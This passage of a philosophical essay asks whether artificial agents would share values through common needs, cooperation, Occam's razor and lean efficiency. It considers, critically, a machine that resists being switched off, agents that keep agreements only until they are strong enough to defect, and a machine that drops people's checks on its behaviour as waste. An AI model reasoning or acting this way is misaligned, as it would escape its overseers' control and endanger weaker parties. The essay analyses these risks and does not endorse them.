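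Another added premise is that someone interferes with an agent's freedom and well-being if and only if the agent can't have them. Taken literally, this would make some agent responsible whenever an earthquake damages someone's health. The computer check shows that the conclusion follows from the premises, but people still have to decide whether to believe them. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller don't claim otherwise, since they aimed to show that computers can handle complex ethical theories, not to defend this one.

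Even if the premises were all true, the comparison with squaring the circle would be misleading. No machine can square the circle, but a machine could violate Gewirth's principle, and the theorem would imply only that it was being inconsistent. Kornai acknowledges that people live with contradictions all the time, for example when they eat cheesecake while thinking they shouldn't. He hopes for a further theorem, that no reasoning system can be more powerful than its rivals unless it also proves the principle. Machines that respected the principle would then tend to win and would restrain the rest. He hasn't proved this, and calls his remarks on it speculative.

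He also worries that machines may fail to recognise people as agents, much as people give little thought to poisoning termites. The formal proof doesn't help with this, because one of its premises implies that anyone who is an agent from their own point of view is also an agent from everyone else's.

Kornai, Bukatin and Zombori (2023), in *Safety without alignment*, favor pursuing the idea anyway, because an AI system may drift away from the human values its designers gave it, while they expect its reasoning to keep improving. They would therefore rather base its ethics on reasoning. They propose testing designs in a closed environment where the systems can only prove theorems, and say that much of this is still a research plan. They also suggest that strong protections against killing may matter less to beings that can restart from a copy. Two agents could therefore agree that everyone has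 a right to what they need in order to act, but disagree about what that includes.

### Goods as a measure of fair shares

John Rawls made a more modest use of common means in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). His "primary goods" are things a rational person wants whatever else they want. They include rights and liberties, opportunities, income and wealth, and the social conditions for self-respect. Rawls used them as a public standard for comparing how well off citizens are. If one person wants to raise a family and another wants to translate Homer, there is no agreed scale for comparing their success, but anyone can compare their incomes and liberties.

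Rawls imagined people choosing the basic rules of their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", where they don't know their place in it or even their own aims. They are in much the same position as an agent that will learn its final goal in a hundred years. They all want primary goods because these will help with whatever aims they turn out to have. Rawls argued that they would choose equal basic liberties, fair opportunities, and only those inequalities of wealth that benefit the worst off.

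Rawls used common means to decide what a society should share out, whereas Mijic wanted agents to adopt them as final goals. The veil of ignorance makes the shares fair by stopping people from favouring themselves, and Rawls included it because he already regarded citizens as free and equal. An agent that knows it is strong has no selfish reason to choose as if it didn't know.

Econlib's *Egalitarianism as Prudence* objects that primary goods must be ends as well as means, because it is hard to see what makes a completed life plan worthwhile apart from enjoying the goods that go into it. That seems wrong about many plans. A translator may spend her income on dictionaries and free afternoons, but she enjoys Homer, not the income itself. Some people value liberty or self-respect for its own sake, but Rawls can use these goods as a measure whether or not they do.

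### From self-preservation to agreements

The argument from cooperation doesn't depend on selfishness being contradictory. Thomas Hobbes, in *Leviathan* (1651), described people with no government who want above all to stay alive. They are nearly equal, since even the weakest can kill the strongest by stealth or with the help of others. When two people want the same thing and can't both have it, they become enemies, and even someone with modest wants has a reason to strike first. The result is a war in which nobody can farm, build or trade with any confidence.

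Hobbes thought it was rational for each person to seek peace where there is hope of getting it, to give up their claim to everything if others will do the same, and to keep the covenants they make. A covenant is an agreement in which at least one side has to trust the other to do its part later. Hobbes thought promises alone were too weak, so he wanted people to set up a sovereign with the power to punish those who broke them. On this account, each person comes to support rules that protect everyone, without needing to value anyone else's survival.

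Hobbes answered the "fool" who breaks agreements whenever it benefits him. He argued that other people will accept a known cheat as an ally only by mistake, and that nobody can safely rely on their mistakes.

In Hobbes's account, people can't promise not to resist someone who comes to kill them, because they enter the social contract in order to live. A machine that reasoned the same way could agree to respect property and tell the truth, but not to let people switch it off. An agent that cared only about its goal could agree to be switched off, if it had a successor that would pursue the goal well enough.

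The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart revised this argument in *The Concept of Law* (1961). He assumed only that most people want to keep living, and listed five truisms that make certain rules necessary for any lasting society. He called these rules the minimum content of natural law. The last column below adds agents to which each truism might not apply.

| Hart's truism | What it supports | Possible exception |
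|---|---|---|
| People can easily hurt one another | Limits on violence | A program with many backups |
| They are approximately equal | Mutual restraint and compromise | A machine far stronger than its neighbours |
| Their altruism is limited | Rules against harming others | Copies that share one final goal |
| Resources are limited | Some form of property | An agent whose goal requires almost nothing |
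| Their understanding and strength of will are limited | Punishment for those who cheat | Agents that can verify and bind one another's future choices |

Hart insisted that these facts could have been different. If people had shells so hard that nobody could injure anybody, a rule against killing would have little point. Approximate equality matters especially, because it gives people a reason both to accept the rules and to keep them. Even the strongest person loses the advantage of strength while asleep, but a machine doesn't have to sleep. Hart also noted that states differ in strength far more than people do, so powerful states are harder to punish. He didn't think the minimum rules would always protect everyone, since slave-owning societies had followed them among the masters but denied their benefits to the slaves.

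### Two proposals for artificial agents

Mark Waser proposed a universal system of ethics in 2008, partly in reply to Omohundro's warning that machines would pursue resources as ruthlessly as human sociopaths unless their goals prevented it. In *Implementing a Safe “Seed” Self* (2014), Waser restates his answer that any agent with enough foresight will realise it can ignore others' interests only until they band together against it. This is close to Hobbes's reply to the fool. Joshua Fox and Carl Shulman had already objected that the agent may be too powerful for others to threaten.

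Waser responds that many diverse agents will achieve more than a single immense agent, so sociability will eventually prevail even if no one can threaten the strongest agent. He concedes that a badly designed machine could behave like a sociopath for long enough to be a problem, which is a large concession because people might not survive that long. He therefore wants designers to build in moral emotions that the machine can't remove, including an aversion to being without equals.

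Waser's method of scoring actions is more promising. He lists instrumental goals that nearly all agents share, among them survival, efficiency, self-improvement and belonging to a community. A machine would judge an action by how far it helped or hindered other agents in achieving these goals. The shared goals would then measure how well others are doing, much as Rawls's primary goods do, and the machine could apply this measure to agents whose final goals it didn't know. Its concern for those agents would come from its designers.

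Morris (2025), in *Rational Superautotrophic Diplomacy (SupraAD)*, goes further and calls self-preservation and autonomy universal prerequisites for intelligence. Morris finds signs of the same tendencies in cells, slime moulds and economies. If intelligent systems naturally resist control, people can't safely impose values on a superior machine and will have to negotiate with it, using convergent goals that both sides depend on.

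The claim about intelligence is too strong, because an agent that shuts itself down in favour of a better successor may be reasoning well. Sharing a goal also does not make agents depend on each other. Two agents that both want to survive have something to negotiate about only if each can affect the other's chances of survival.

Morris blames much of the conflict in human thinking on people being heterotrophs, which must consume other organisms for energy. A machine that did not inherit this need might be less inclined to treat every gain as someone else's loss. Hart similarly wrote that if people could take food from the air, as plants do, they would have less need for property. But plants also compete, as Tyler's trees do for sunlight.

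### How much the future has to matter

The prisoner's dilemma is a game in which two agents each choose whether to cooperate or defect. One version gives an agent the following payoffs.

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| The agent cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| The agent defects | 5 | 1 |

If two selfish agents play once, each does better by defecting whatever the other does, so they get 1 each when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. In Hobbes's account, people are in this position before they have a sovereign.

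Repetition can change the result. Suppose each agent cooperates until the other defects, and then defects for ever. Let w be the weight an agent gives to the next round compared with this one. Steady cooperation is worth 3/(1 − w) in total. Defecting now earns 5, followed by 1 in every later round. Cooperation therefore holds if

3/(1 − w) ≥ 5 + w/(1 − w)

which is true when w is at least 0.5. If the agents are more forgiving and repay each defection with just one of their own, cheating costs less and w has to be at least 2/3.

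The weight depends on both patience and the chance of meeting again. An agent that values the next round at 90% of this one, but has only a 50% chance of playing it, has a weight of 0.45 and will defect. Patience also made agents in the fork example more likely to avoid shutdown, so the agents with the most reason to stay in existence are often the ones with the most reason to cooperate.

Cooperation is possible above the threshold but not guaranteed. If each agent expects the other to defect in every round, defecting is still the best reply. If they know which round is the last, they have no reason to cooperate in it, and then none in the round before, and so on back to the start. Cooperation also requires each agent to be able to tell when the other has cheated. The argument for cooperation therefore doesn't apply to an agent that has one task left or can cheat unseen.

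Laws can change the payoffs. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that mismatched goals would put people and human-level AI systems into strategic competition, and that existing law would make violence more likely. Their title suggests that giving AI systems rights would make people safer. Suppose a legal right to keep what it earned raised an AI system's payoff from cooperation from 3 to 4. The weight it had to give the next round to keep cooperating would fall from 0.5 to 0.25. A right of this kind doesn't depend on Gewirth's third step, because people would grant it to give the system something to lose.

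### When one agent is much stronger

In the repeated game, each agent can punish the other by reducing its payoff from 3 to 1. A strong agent may lose less from punishment. If it would still get 2.5 a round after cooperation broke down, it would cooperate only if it valued the next round at least 0.8 times as much as the current one. If it would get 3 or more, no amount of patience would make it cooperate.

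Suppose a strong agent can trade with a weak one for a total gain of 60 over the whole future. It could instead try to seize everything the weak agent has, worth 100, with a 95% chance of success and a cost of 5 whether it succeeds or not. Seizure is then worth

0.95 × 100 − 5 = 90

so a strong agent that cares only about its own gain will choose it. The weak agent needs its resources just as much as before, but that need doesn't enter the calculation. The regions model of taking resources gave the same answer.

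The weak agent could change this calculation in several ways. It could raise the attacker's losses from an attack above 35 units, or make itself less worth robbing, for instance by using Omohundro's energy encryption to destroy part of what it holds. If the attacker could expect to capture only 68 units, seizure would be worth slightly less than trade.

Omohundro (2009), in *Creating a Cooperative Future*, describes a more general defence, which he calls "Mutually Assured Distraction". Agents in conflict would make their own structure so complicated that rivals had to waste resources on understanding it. He thinks this waste would give all sides a reason to prefer peace. The defence may even protect some weaker agents, because setting a hard problem can take far less computation than solving it. This protection has limits, and an agent that merely possesses useful matter may not be able to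 defend it this way.

The weak agent may also produce something that the strong agent can't take by force. Suppose trade brought in 60 every year, while seizure brought in 100 once and ended the supply. The strong agent would do better to trade as long as it valued each year's income more than 2/5 as much as the previous year's. A weak agent with skills that the strong agent can't copy is therefore much safer than one with only a stockpile.

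If none of that works, the weak agent could offer better terms. On average, an attack would leave the strong agent with 90 units and the weak one with 5, and the attack itself would use up the other 5. Both could therefore gain from a deal that gave the strong agent 92 and the weak one 8. This would keep the peace, but not on the terms that Gewirth or Rawls had in mind. The deal is also fragile, because a weak agent that has handed over most of its resources may find it even harder to resist the next demand.

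### Which rules follow, and for whom

Common needs support a short list of rules. Agents should not attack one another, should leave each other's holdings alone and should keep their agreements. Each has a selfish reason to follow these rules with others it will probably meet again, provided that they can detect cheating and that losing their cooperation would harm it enough to outweigh the gain from cheating. Following the rules is therefore an instrumental goal that agents can share even if their final goals are entirely different. Saving energy is another such goal, but it is useful in a wider range of situations.

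A cooperative arrangement does not protect those outside it. Two powerful agents can keep every promise they make to each other while dividing up a third agent's territory. Infants, animals and future generations have little or nothing to bargain with, and people might be in the same position when dealing with a much more capable machine.

An agent can also leave the arrangement as it grows stronger. With the payoffs above, trade is better than seizure until the chance of a successful seizure passes 65%. An agent that expected to reach that point would have good reason to keep its agreements until then, so its record while weak would be poor evidence of what it would do later.

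The rules would be more durable if agents came to value them for their own sake. If others could inspect an agent's goals, it might attract more partners by wanting to keep its word, and that goal could outlast the balance of power that first made it useful. But the agent would have reason to adopt the goal only if it expected to gain more from the extra partners than it might later gain by cheating. Agents that expect to become dominant have the least reason to adopt it, even though their promises matter most to everyone else.

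Gewirth's principle would protect the weak without any of these conditions, but only if his third step holds. If it fails, an agent's concern for those who have nothing to offer must come from something other than their needs and the agent's own interests. An agent that already has such concern can still use its knowledge of common needs to be fairly confident that a stranger will be better off alive, free and supplied with energy, even without knowing the stranger's goals.

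## Occam's razor as a rule common to all reasoners

Agreements between agents depend on how strong each agent is and how often they expect to meet. A rule of reasoning depends on neither, so every agent may be more likely to share it. The best-known candidate is Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. It is named after the medieval philosopher William of Ockham, who wrote that "plurality should not be posited without necessity".

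### From limited resources to the razor

A case for the razor as a universal rule can start from what agents need:

1. Every agent must predict.
2. Making predictions, and storing the information they require, uses resources.
3. Simpler hypotheses use fewer resources, so every agent should prefer them.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a version of the first step. They consider an agent that can carry out goals made up of as many as n subgoals, and that succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent. An observer gives the agent a series of either-or goals and watches which option it pursues. From these choices alone, the observer can estimate the probability P that an action will lead to a particular result, with an error of at most

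√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

If the agent can handle 101 subgoals and succeeds at least half as often as the best possible agent, the observer can estimate a 50% chance to within 10 percentage points. The agent's behaviour must therefore contain a fairly accurate model of its surroundings. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that act partly at random or can't see everything around them.

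Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent concerned only with the immediate result of its next action need not have such a model. The first step therefore holds for agents that plan ahead competently.

Evidence for the other two steps comes from physics. Still, Sivak and colleagues (2012), in *The thermodynamics of prediction*, study systems whose state changes in response to a fluctuating signal, as a molecule's might. The state holds some memory of the signal, and part of that memory helps to predict what the signal will do next. They prove that the energy such a system wastes, on average, when the signal changes is

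kT ln 2 × (bits remembered − bits that help to predict)

Here kT ln 2 is Landauer's limit for erasing one bit. A system that remembers five bits, of which only three help to predict the next change, wastes about 5.7 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. This is tiny, but a system can't reach maximum efficiency while it stores useless details. The proof assumes that the system doesn't affect the signal, so it applies better to an observer than to an agent that acts on its surroundings.

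The argument is convincing when two hypotheses predict equally well, because the more complicated one then uses extra resources for no benefit. It also fits Omohundro's view that self-improving systems will allocate computation by the same principle as physical resources. But "prefer" could mean either believing the simpler theory or adopting it as a working theory, a distinction the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simplicity* makes. An engineer can design a bridge with Newton's laws while knowing that Einstein's are more accurate. Limited resources give an agent a reason to use simple hypotheses, but they don't make those hypotheses more likely to be true.

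*Algorithmic Randomness as Foundation of Inductive Reasoning and Artificial Intelligence* (2011) describes some scientists who like elegant theories and others who like theories that are easy to compute with. It also claims that simple explanations are more likely to predict correctly, which is a stronger claim and needs a separate argument.

### Better predictions

Minimum description length is a way of making the razor exact. The agent adds the length of a hypothesis, H, to the length of the data, D, given that hypothesis, and chooses the hypothesis with the lowest total:

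L(H) + L(D | H)

L(D | H) covers whatever the hypothesis fails to predict. Suppose a sensor takes 1,000 binary readings, and the agent needs 10 bits to record the position of each reading that a hypothesis gets wrong.

| Hypothesis | Length of hypothesis (bits) | Wrong readings | Length of data given hypothesis (bits) | Total (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every reading is 0 | 20 | 95 | 950 | 970 |
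| Every tenth reading is 1 and the rest are 0 | 40 | 5 | 50 | 90 |
| The same, with a special rule for each exception | 240 | 0 | 0 | 240 |

The shortest hypothesis leaves too much unexplained, and the most accurate one needs special rules that take up more space than the exceptions they explain. If those exceptions were sensor faults, the special rules would also be useless for predicting new readings, a problem statisticians call overfitting.

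Schmidhuber (2003), in *The New AI*, objects that someone applying this method must first choose a class of hypotheses and a way of coding the data, which leaves room for many ad hoc decisions. Ray Solomonoff's approach, published in 1964, considers every possible computer program instead. It gives a program p of l(p) bits a weight of 2 to the power of minus l(p). The weight of some data x is then the sum

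M(x) = Σ 2^(−l(p))

over all the programs whose output begins with x. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, suggests thinking of this, roughly, as the chance of getting x by feeding random bits to a computer. Each extra bit in a program halves the chance of producing that program.

If two programs fit the data equally well and one is 10 bits shorter, the shorter one gets 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times the weight. The longer program can get equal weight if it makes the data 1,024 times as probable, because that saves 10 bits in describing the data. Minimum description length also balances the length of a hypothesis against how much it shortens the description of the data.

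A result in *Solomonoff induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) seems to explain why such weights should work. Suppose an agent combines the predictions of many programs according to their weights, and loses −log₂ q bits whenever an event it gave probability q occurs. Its total loss exceeds that of any program with starting weight w by at most −log₂ w bits. A program with a starting weight of 1/1,024 can therefore never get more than 10 bits ahead of the agent, however long the agent keeps predicting.

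But this guarantee holds for any set of weights, so it doesn't justify giving shorter programs larger weights. An agent can't avoid the razor completely. There are infinitely many programs and their weights can't add up to more than 1, so every program beyond some length must have a tiny weight. The agent could still put nearly all its weight on one program a million bits long.

Real agents also can't follow Solomonoff's method exactly, because it isn't computable. Sterkenburg gives a short version of an argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam that no computable predictor can learn every computable pattern. For any computable predictor, we can build a sequence by always choosing a next bit to which the predictor gives a probability of at most one half. The sequence follows a computable rule that the predictor will never learn.

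### Cheaper thinking

A short hypothesis can take a lot of computation to use. *Efficiency Theory* (Yampolskiy, 2011) repeats an example from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, "the first prime larger than 2^43,112,609 − 1". The phrase picks out exactly one number, but working out its digits could take an enormous amount of computation. Schmidhuber describes a very short program that runs every possible program, a little at a time. If our universe is computable, this program will eventually compute it, but nobody could use it to forecast tomorrow's weather.

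The more probable hypothesis may therefore take more computation to use. Suppose program A is 100 bits long and takes a trillion steps to make a prediction, while program B is 110 bits long and takes a thousand. If both fit the data, Solomonoff's method gives A 1,024 times the weight of B, but an agent that needs an answer quickly may have to use B.

Schmidhuber's speed prior bases the weights on the fastest way of producing the data instead of the shortest. Imagine a computer that writes a random program by tossing a coin for each bit, starting with a time allowance of one step. Every new bit halves the allowance. When the program uses up its time, the computer tosses the coin again and either doubles the allowance or stops. To finish, a program of l bits that runs for T steps needs l tosses to give the right bits and about l + log₂ T more to give it enough time. Its weight is therefore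 roughly

2^(−2l) / T

By this measure, B gets about 950 times the weight of A. The speed prior also has the advantage that an agent can compute its predictions to any accuracy it wants.

Schmidhuber assumes that some machine computes the universe, and thinks it plausible that this machine has limited resources. Data that are hard to compute should then be rare. This is his justification for the speed prior, which doesn't rely on the agent's own shortage of computing time. The prior therefore settles the conflict between accuracy and computing time only if he is right about the universe. If he is wrong, an agent short of time may still have to use B, but it will have no reason to trust B over A where they disagree.

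Yampolskiy defines intelligence as the ability to design algorithms more efficient than brute force, which tries every possible answer. To find a name in an alphabetical list of a million, brute force may need a million checks. An algorithm that starts in the middle and repeatedly discards the half that can't contain the name needs about 20. Yampolskiy also describes Occam's razor as choosing the most efficient hypothesis that fits the data, by which he means the most succinct.

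If this definition is right, all intelligent agents have some ability to save computation. But they need not all prefer simplicity, because Yampolskiy also calls brute force the simplest algorithm to discover, understand and implement, and improving on it often means accepting a more complicated procedure to save time. Agents can also trade time for memory, so an agent short of time might store a long table of answers that an agent short of memory would recompute.

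### What different agents would find simple

Two agents that both prefer short hypotheses may disagree about which ones are short. Neth considers someone who has seen ten zeros and must predict the next digit. In the programming language Python, a program that prints zeros forever is shorter than one that prints ten zeros and then ones. But the second program could be shorter in a language with different basic commands. An agent that measured length in that language would expect a one.

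A program of fixed length can translate between any two such languages, so the length of a hypothesis in one differs from its length in the other by at most a constant. But the constant can be large. If it is 200 bits, a hypothesis that is 10 bits shorter than its rival in one language could be up to 390 bits longer in the other.

Evidence can overcome even that difference. If one hypothesis correctly predicts every reading with certainty and its rival always gives even odds, each reading shifts the balance by one bit, so 390 readings would make the two equally probable. But an agent that has seen fewer than a million readings can't use them to distinguish "always zero" from "zero for the first million readings, then one". Neth notes that ideal Solomonoff reasoners eventually converge on the same predictions. Real agents can use only computable approximations, which don't always converge.

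Goertzel (2020), in *Grounding Occam's Razor in a Formal Theory of Simplicity*, points out that an agent can't choose the simplest language without already having a measure of simplicity. He also considers defining the simplest hypothesis as the one a physical system can represent with the least energy. But this definition relies on physics, and physicists choose their theories partly for simplicity, so it is circular too. The circularity matters less if the aim is only to save energy, since an agent uses energy whatever it believes about physics. Even so, a hypothesis that takes little energy to store in one agent's hardware may take a lot in another's.

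The razor also doesn't always improve prediction. According to a no-free-lunch theorem in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011), if every way of labelling a set of cases is equally likely, all learning methods do equally badly on unseen cases. With two possible labels, they are wrong half the time. After three zeros, for example, a fourth zero is as likely as a one, so the simpler guess has no advantage. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) adds that a preference for simplicity can still do much better than chance when the pattern to be learned is simpler than the most complex one possible.

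If all data were equally likely, hardly any would contain a useful pattern. Fewer than one bit string in a thousand has a description more than 10 bits shorter than itself. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) observes that highly complex data, which lack such patterns, are extremely uncommon in practice. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) argues that a learner need only assume that its environment has some structure. This seems reasonable for any agent that plans, since planning is pointless if the agent can never predict better than chance. But a structure that is simple in one agent's language could still be complicated in another's.

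In *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023), Sterkenburg defends a version of the razor that doesn't assume the truth is simple. It applies to the whole set of hypotheses an agent considers. Suppose each of several false hypotheses has a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching ten observations by luck. If the agent considers ten of them, the chance that at least one will match is about 1%. If it considers 10,000 independent ones, a match is almost certain. An agent can therefore trust a good fit more if it started with fewer hypotheses. This version of the razor favours considering fewer hypotheses, but each one can be as complicated as the agent likes.

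Goertzel concludes that agents may share only a weaker rule, which he calls the "Meta-Razor": to understand the world, use some measure of simplicity. Program length and running time both qualify, so two agents could follow this rule and still rank hypotheses in ways that nobody can compare. Human statisticians already disagree about how much weight to give simplicity. With 1,000 data points, the Bayesian Information Criterion penalises each model parameter about three and a half times as heavily as the Akaike Information Criterion.

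Goertzel doesn't think even the weaker rule suits every combination of agent, environment and goal. For agents that follow it, he recommends using several measures together and keeping any hypothesis that no other beats on all of them. Programs A and B would both be kept, since A is shorter and B is faster. A program of 120 bits that took two trillion steps would be rejected. Agents that weighed length and speed differently could still agree to reject it, provided they used the same measures of each.

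### Agreeing on the facts

Even complete agreement about hypotheses wouldn't settle what to do. Suppose two hypotheses fit the evidence equally well, but the simpler one implies that a mushroom is safe and the other, 10 bits longer, implies that it is deadly. The odds are then 1,024 to 1 in favour of safety. If the agent assigns a utility of 1 to a meal and −10,000 to death, eating the mushroom has an expected utility of about −9, so the agent shouldn't eat it. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) calls the razor's wider relevance to decisions obscure, and this example suggests why. An agent has to weigh the less likely hypothesis too, and how much that hypothesis matters depends on what the agent values.

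Suppose that a doctor and a poisoner use the same language, have the same evidence and apply the same razor. Both conclude that a certain dose of a drug kills nine people in ten. If a patient's survival counts as 0 for both, and death as −1 for the doctor and 1 for the poisoner, the dose has an expected utility of −0.9 for the doctor and 0.9 for the poisoner. The razor helped them work out the probabilities, but not what each outcome is worth to them. Planning takes a goal as well as a model of the world, as Richens and colleagues note, and a better model would make the poisoner more dangerous.

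The razor may not even help one agent work out what another wants. A chess player who always loses could be trying to win but playing badly, or could be skilled and losing on purpose. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) argues that choosing the simplest explanation of someone's behaviour doesn't solve this problem, because some absurd explanations are simpler than any reasonable one.

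Still and colleagues' result gives agents a reason to discard information that doesn't help them predict. But *Intelligence as Useful Structure* (2026) points out that thermodynamics alone doesn't determine which distinctions are relevant, because that depends partly on the agent's goals.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes philosophers who value simplicity in theories for its own sake, often on aesthetic grounds, and mentions W. V. Quine's taste for "desert landscapes". But the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science warns against treating the razor as an ultimate principle, because its sound uses usually depend on assumptions about the world. An agent that wanted only short descriptions could switch off its sensors, so that it had no data to explain, or clear a forest, because bare ground is easier to describe. An agent that uses the razor to make better predictions has no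 reason to do either.

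## Efficiency and lean principles as a common value

An agent that keeps its theories simple may still waste energy, time and materials in everything else it does. Lean principles, manufacturing rules for removing every activity that adds no value to the product, apply to all three.

Taiichi Ohno, a Toyota executive, and his colleagues developed lean principles after the Second World War. *Lean Thinking* (Womack and Jones, 1996) brought them to a wider audience. The book defines waste, or *muda* in Japanese, as any human activity that uses resources but creates no value. According to the book, only the final customer can define value, by wanting a particular product at a particular price and time.

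A manager starts by finding out what the customer values, then lists every step in making it and removes those that add nothing. The remaining steps should follow one another without a pause, and the factory should make things only when a customer asks for them. Then the manager looks for more waste.

When the jet engine maker Pratt & Whitney listed its production steps, it found that its suppliers were pouring metal ingots ten times as heavy as the finished parts. The suppliers thought large ingots were efficient, but ninety percent of the very expensive metal became scrap. Taiichi Ohno wanted managers to judge efficiency across the whole system. According to Jon Miller's *The Toyota Production System by Taiichi Ohno, Chapter 2 Pt.1*, Ohno thought an improvement counted only if it lowered the cost of making the amount required.

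Ohno listed seven kinds of waste. The last column below gives cases in which the same activity would serve somebody's goal.

| Ohno's waste | In a factory | Where it could serve a goal |
|---|---|---|
| Overproduction | Making more than customers want | A machine that wants as many paperclips as possible |
| Waiting | Standing idle until parts arrive | A civilisation sleeping until the universe cools |
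| Transportation | Moving goods about needlessly | A scenic railway |
| Processing itself | Polishing a surface nobody sees | A craftsman who enjoys polishing |
| Inventory | Storing parts nobody needs yet | A reserve against shortages |
| Motion | Walking back and forth for tools | Exercise |
| Defects | Making parts that need repair | Training an inspector to spot faults |

Womack and Jones add an eighth kind of muda (waste), goods and services that don't meet the customer's needs. They write, "Providing the wrong good or service the right way is muda."

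### A rule with a blank in it

The case for leanness as a universal rule is short:

1. Every agent uses resources, and its supply is limited.
2. Whatever it uses on an activity that does nothing for its goals is no longer available for one that does.
3. Every agent therefore has a reason to stop such activities, if stopping them takes less than it saves.

Omohundro's argument for an efficiency drive provides the first step and nearly reaches the conclusion that efficiency is a common value. Womack and Jones say that lean methods work for "practically any activity", though they were advising managers, not describing agents in general. Extending their definition of waste to every agent requires replacing the customer with the agent's final goal.

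The argument seems sound for any agent that still has a use for its resources. But under the rule it supports, what counts as waste depends on each agent's goal. Womack and Jones give an unintended example. Jones took his family from Herefordshire to Crete, and they spent six hours of the 13-hour journey queuing and waiting. He counts those six hours as waste, but he also remarks that airport authorities love long layovers because passengers spend more money. The family and the airport authority could both follow lean principles perfectly and still disagree about whether an hour in the departure lounge was wasted.

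A paperclip factory that owned a forest might likewise treat it as unused stock, since the trees take up land and water and produce no paperclips. Lean principles would then give the factory a reason to clear it. Safety checks could be cut for a similar reason. Womack and Jones class weld inspection as a step that creates no value but is unavoidable with current technology. A machine could class people's checks on its behaviour the same way, and drop them as soon as it could.

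Lean production limits output, because Ohno counted overproduction as waste. But that limit comes from customers. A factory that makes only what they order will stop when the orders stop. If a machine's goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, no number of paperclips would count as overproduction.

Lean principles can also conflict with saving resources for later. Womack and Jones expect that converting to lean production will cut inventories by 90%. Ohno blamed the first farmers, with their yearly harvests and grain stores, for the habit of working in large batches. But a farmer who keeps grain for the winter isn't wasting it. A factory can keep small stocks if its suppliers deliver on time, but an agent that can't count on its next delivery needs a reserve.

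### Saving and leaving

An agent that keeps a large reserve may be keeping it from everyone else. Suppose a lake holds 100 units of water and a machine needs 30 to do its work. It could pump all 100 into a tank, use 30 and keep 70 for later, or it could pump only 30 and leave the rest in the lake. The machine is equally efficient either way, but its neighbours have nothing to drink in the first case and 70 units in the second.

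The instrumental argument for resource preservation supports storing water in the tank, because it is safe from the neighbours there and the machine may need it next year. The machine might leave some water for neighbours who could fight or trade for it, but not because it valued thrift.

### Why efficiency can increase total use

An agent that becomes more efficient may still use more resources in total. In the nineteenth century, the economist William Stanley Jevons observed that coal consumption rose as people learned to use coal more efficiently. Luccioni, Strubell and Crawford (2025) apply his observation to artificial intelligence in *From Efficiency Gains to Rebound Effects*. They argue that cheaper, more efficient systems can create demand for new uses, so efficiency gains may not reduce the total resources that AI consumes.

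How large the rebound is depends on the price elasticity of demand, a measure of how strongly buyers respond to a change in price. If the elasticity is a constant e, halving the price multiplies sales by 2 to the power e. Suppose steel is the whole cost of a paperclip, and a factory halves both the steel in each clip and the price. With an elasticity of 1.5, sales rise by a factor of

2^1.5 ≈ 2.8

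Each clip contains half as much steel, so total steel use rises by a factor of 2.8/2, or about 1.4.

| Elasticity | Clips sold, compared with before | Total steel, compared with before |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4 times | 0.7 times |
| 1 | 2 times | The same |
| 1.5 | 2.8 times | 1.4 times |

The result changes if steel is only half the cost. The price then falls by a quarter, and even with an elasticity of 1.5 the factory sells only about 1.5 times as many clips. Total steel use falls by about 23%.

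A rebound that outweighs the saving is therefore possible but not inevitable. Luccioni and colleagues acknowledge that alarming forecasts of energy use during the dot-com boom proved wrong, partly because the forecasters overlooked improvements in data centres. Buyers of AI probably also differ in how much they respond to price. *AI Token Futures Market* (2026) assumes, without measuring it, that small developers respond strongly and that companies with AI at the core of their products respond much less.

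*A Tour of the Jevons Paradox* (2024) says that a more efficient car or computer may well reduce its owner's resource use, but casts doubt on whether total use falls too. Sometimes even the owner's use doesn't fall. On the Clearer Thinking podcast, Anders Sandberg gave the example of people who switched to LED bulbs and began leaving the lights on.

Greater efficiency can also lead a single agent to use more resources. Suppose it would cost a paperclip factory $80 to extract a tonne of ore from under a forest, and the ore would make $60 worth of clips. The factory leaves the forest alone. If it learns to make twice as many clips from each tonne, and they sell at the same price, the ore is worth $120 and the factory has a reason to dig. An agent that wanted exactly 1,000 clips would respond to the same discovery by using half as much ore. The effect of efficiency on resource use therefore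 depends on whether the agent's goal has a point at which it has enough.

### Economy as a law of life

Freitas (1979), in *Xenology*, a book on extraterrestrial life and civilisation, tries to make economy a duty for every living thing. His "thermoethics" holds that all living beings should act to minimise the total entropy of the universe, or to maximise its negentropy, by which he means order and information. He concludes that a race has a duty first to avoid destroying order, then to preserve it, then to create more. He also holds that each race keeps its information in trust for all other life, so his version of thrift, unlike the machine's tank of water, is partly for others' benefit.

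Freitas says that lying is wrong because it fills another mind with useless data, and that sloth is wrong because it adds no order to the universe. He also says that murder is wrong unless it prevents a greater loss of order.

Physics supports this principle less than it seems to. Total entropy doesn't fall, because a living thing builds order inside itself by producing more disorder outside. Even someone building a library adds to the total. An agent that took the principle literally might try to put out the stars to save their fuel. Freitas presumably wants more life and knowledge instead, but then somebody has to decide which kinds of order count, because by a physicist's measure a diamond is more orderly than a cat.

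The principle also would not reliably protect weaker agents. Freitas gives greater rights to beings with more negentropy, and under his Rule of Submission a race should accept a more negentropic race's acts if the information gained exceeds the entropy suffered. Suppose a machine's project would create 100 units of order but destroy 60 units of its neighbours' order. Freitas puts the duty not to destroy first, which might forbid the project, but he also allows an act that reduces order locally if the total rises. A machine could therefore make a good case under these rules for taking its neighbours' planet.

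A description of life isn't a reason to promote what it describes. This is also true of Tyler's opposite view, that living things maximise entropy. In *Does extraterrestrial life have intrinsic value?*, Peters objects to theories that "ask nature to define the good". He is criticising forms of responsibility ethics, but his objection applies equally to thermoethics.

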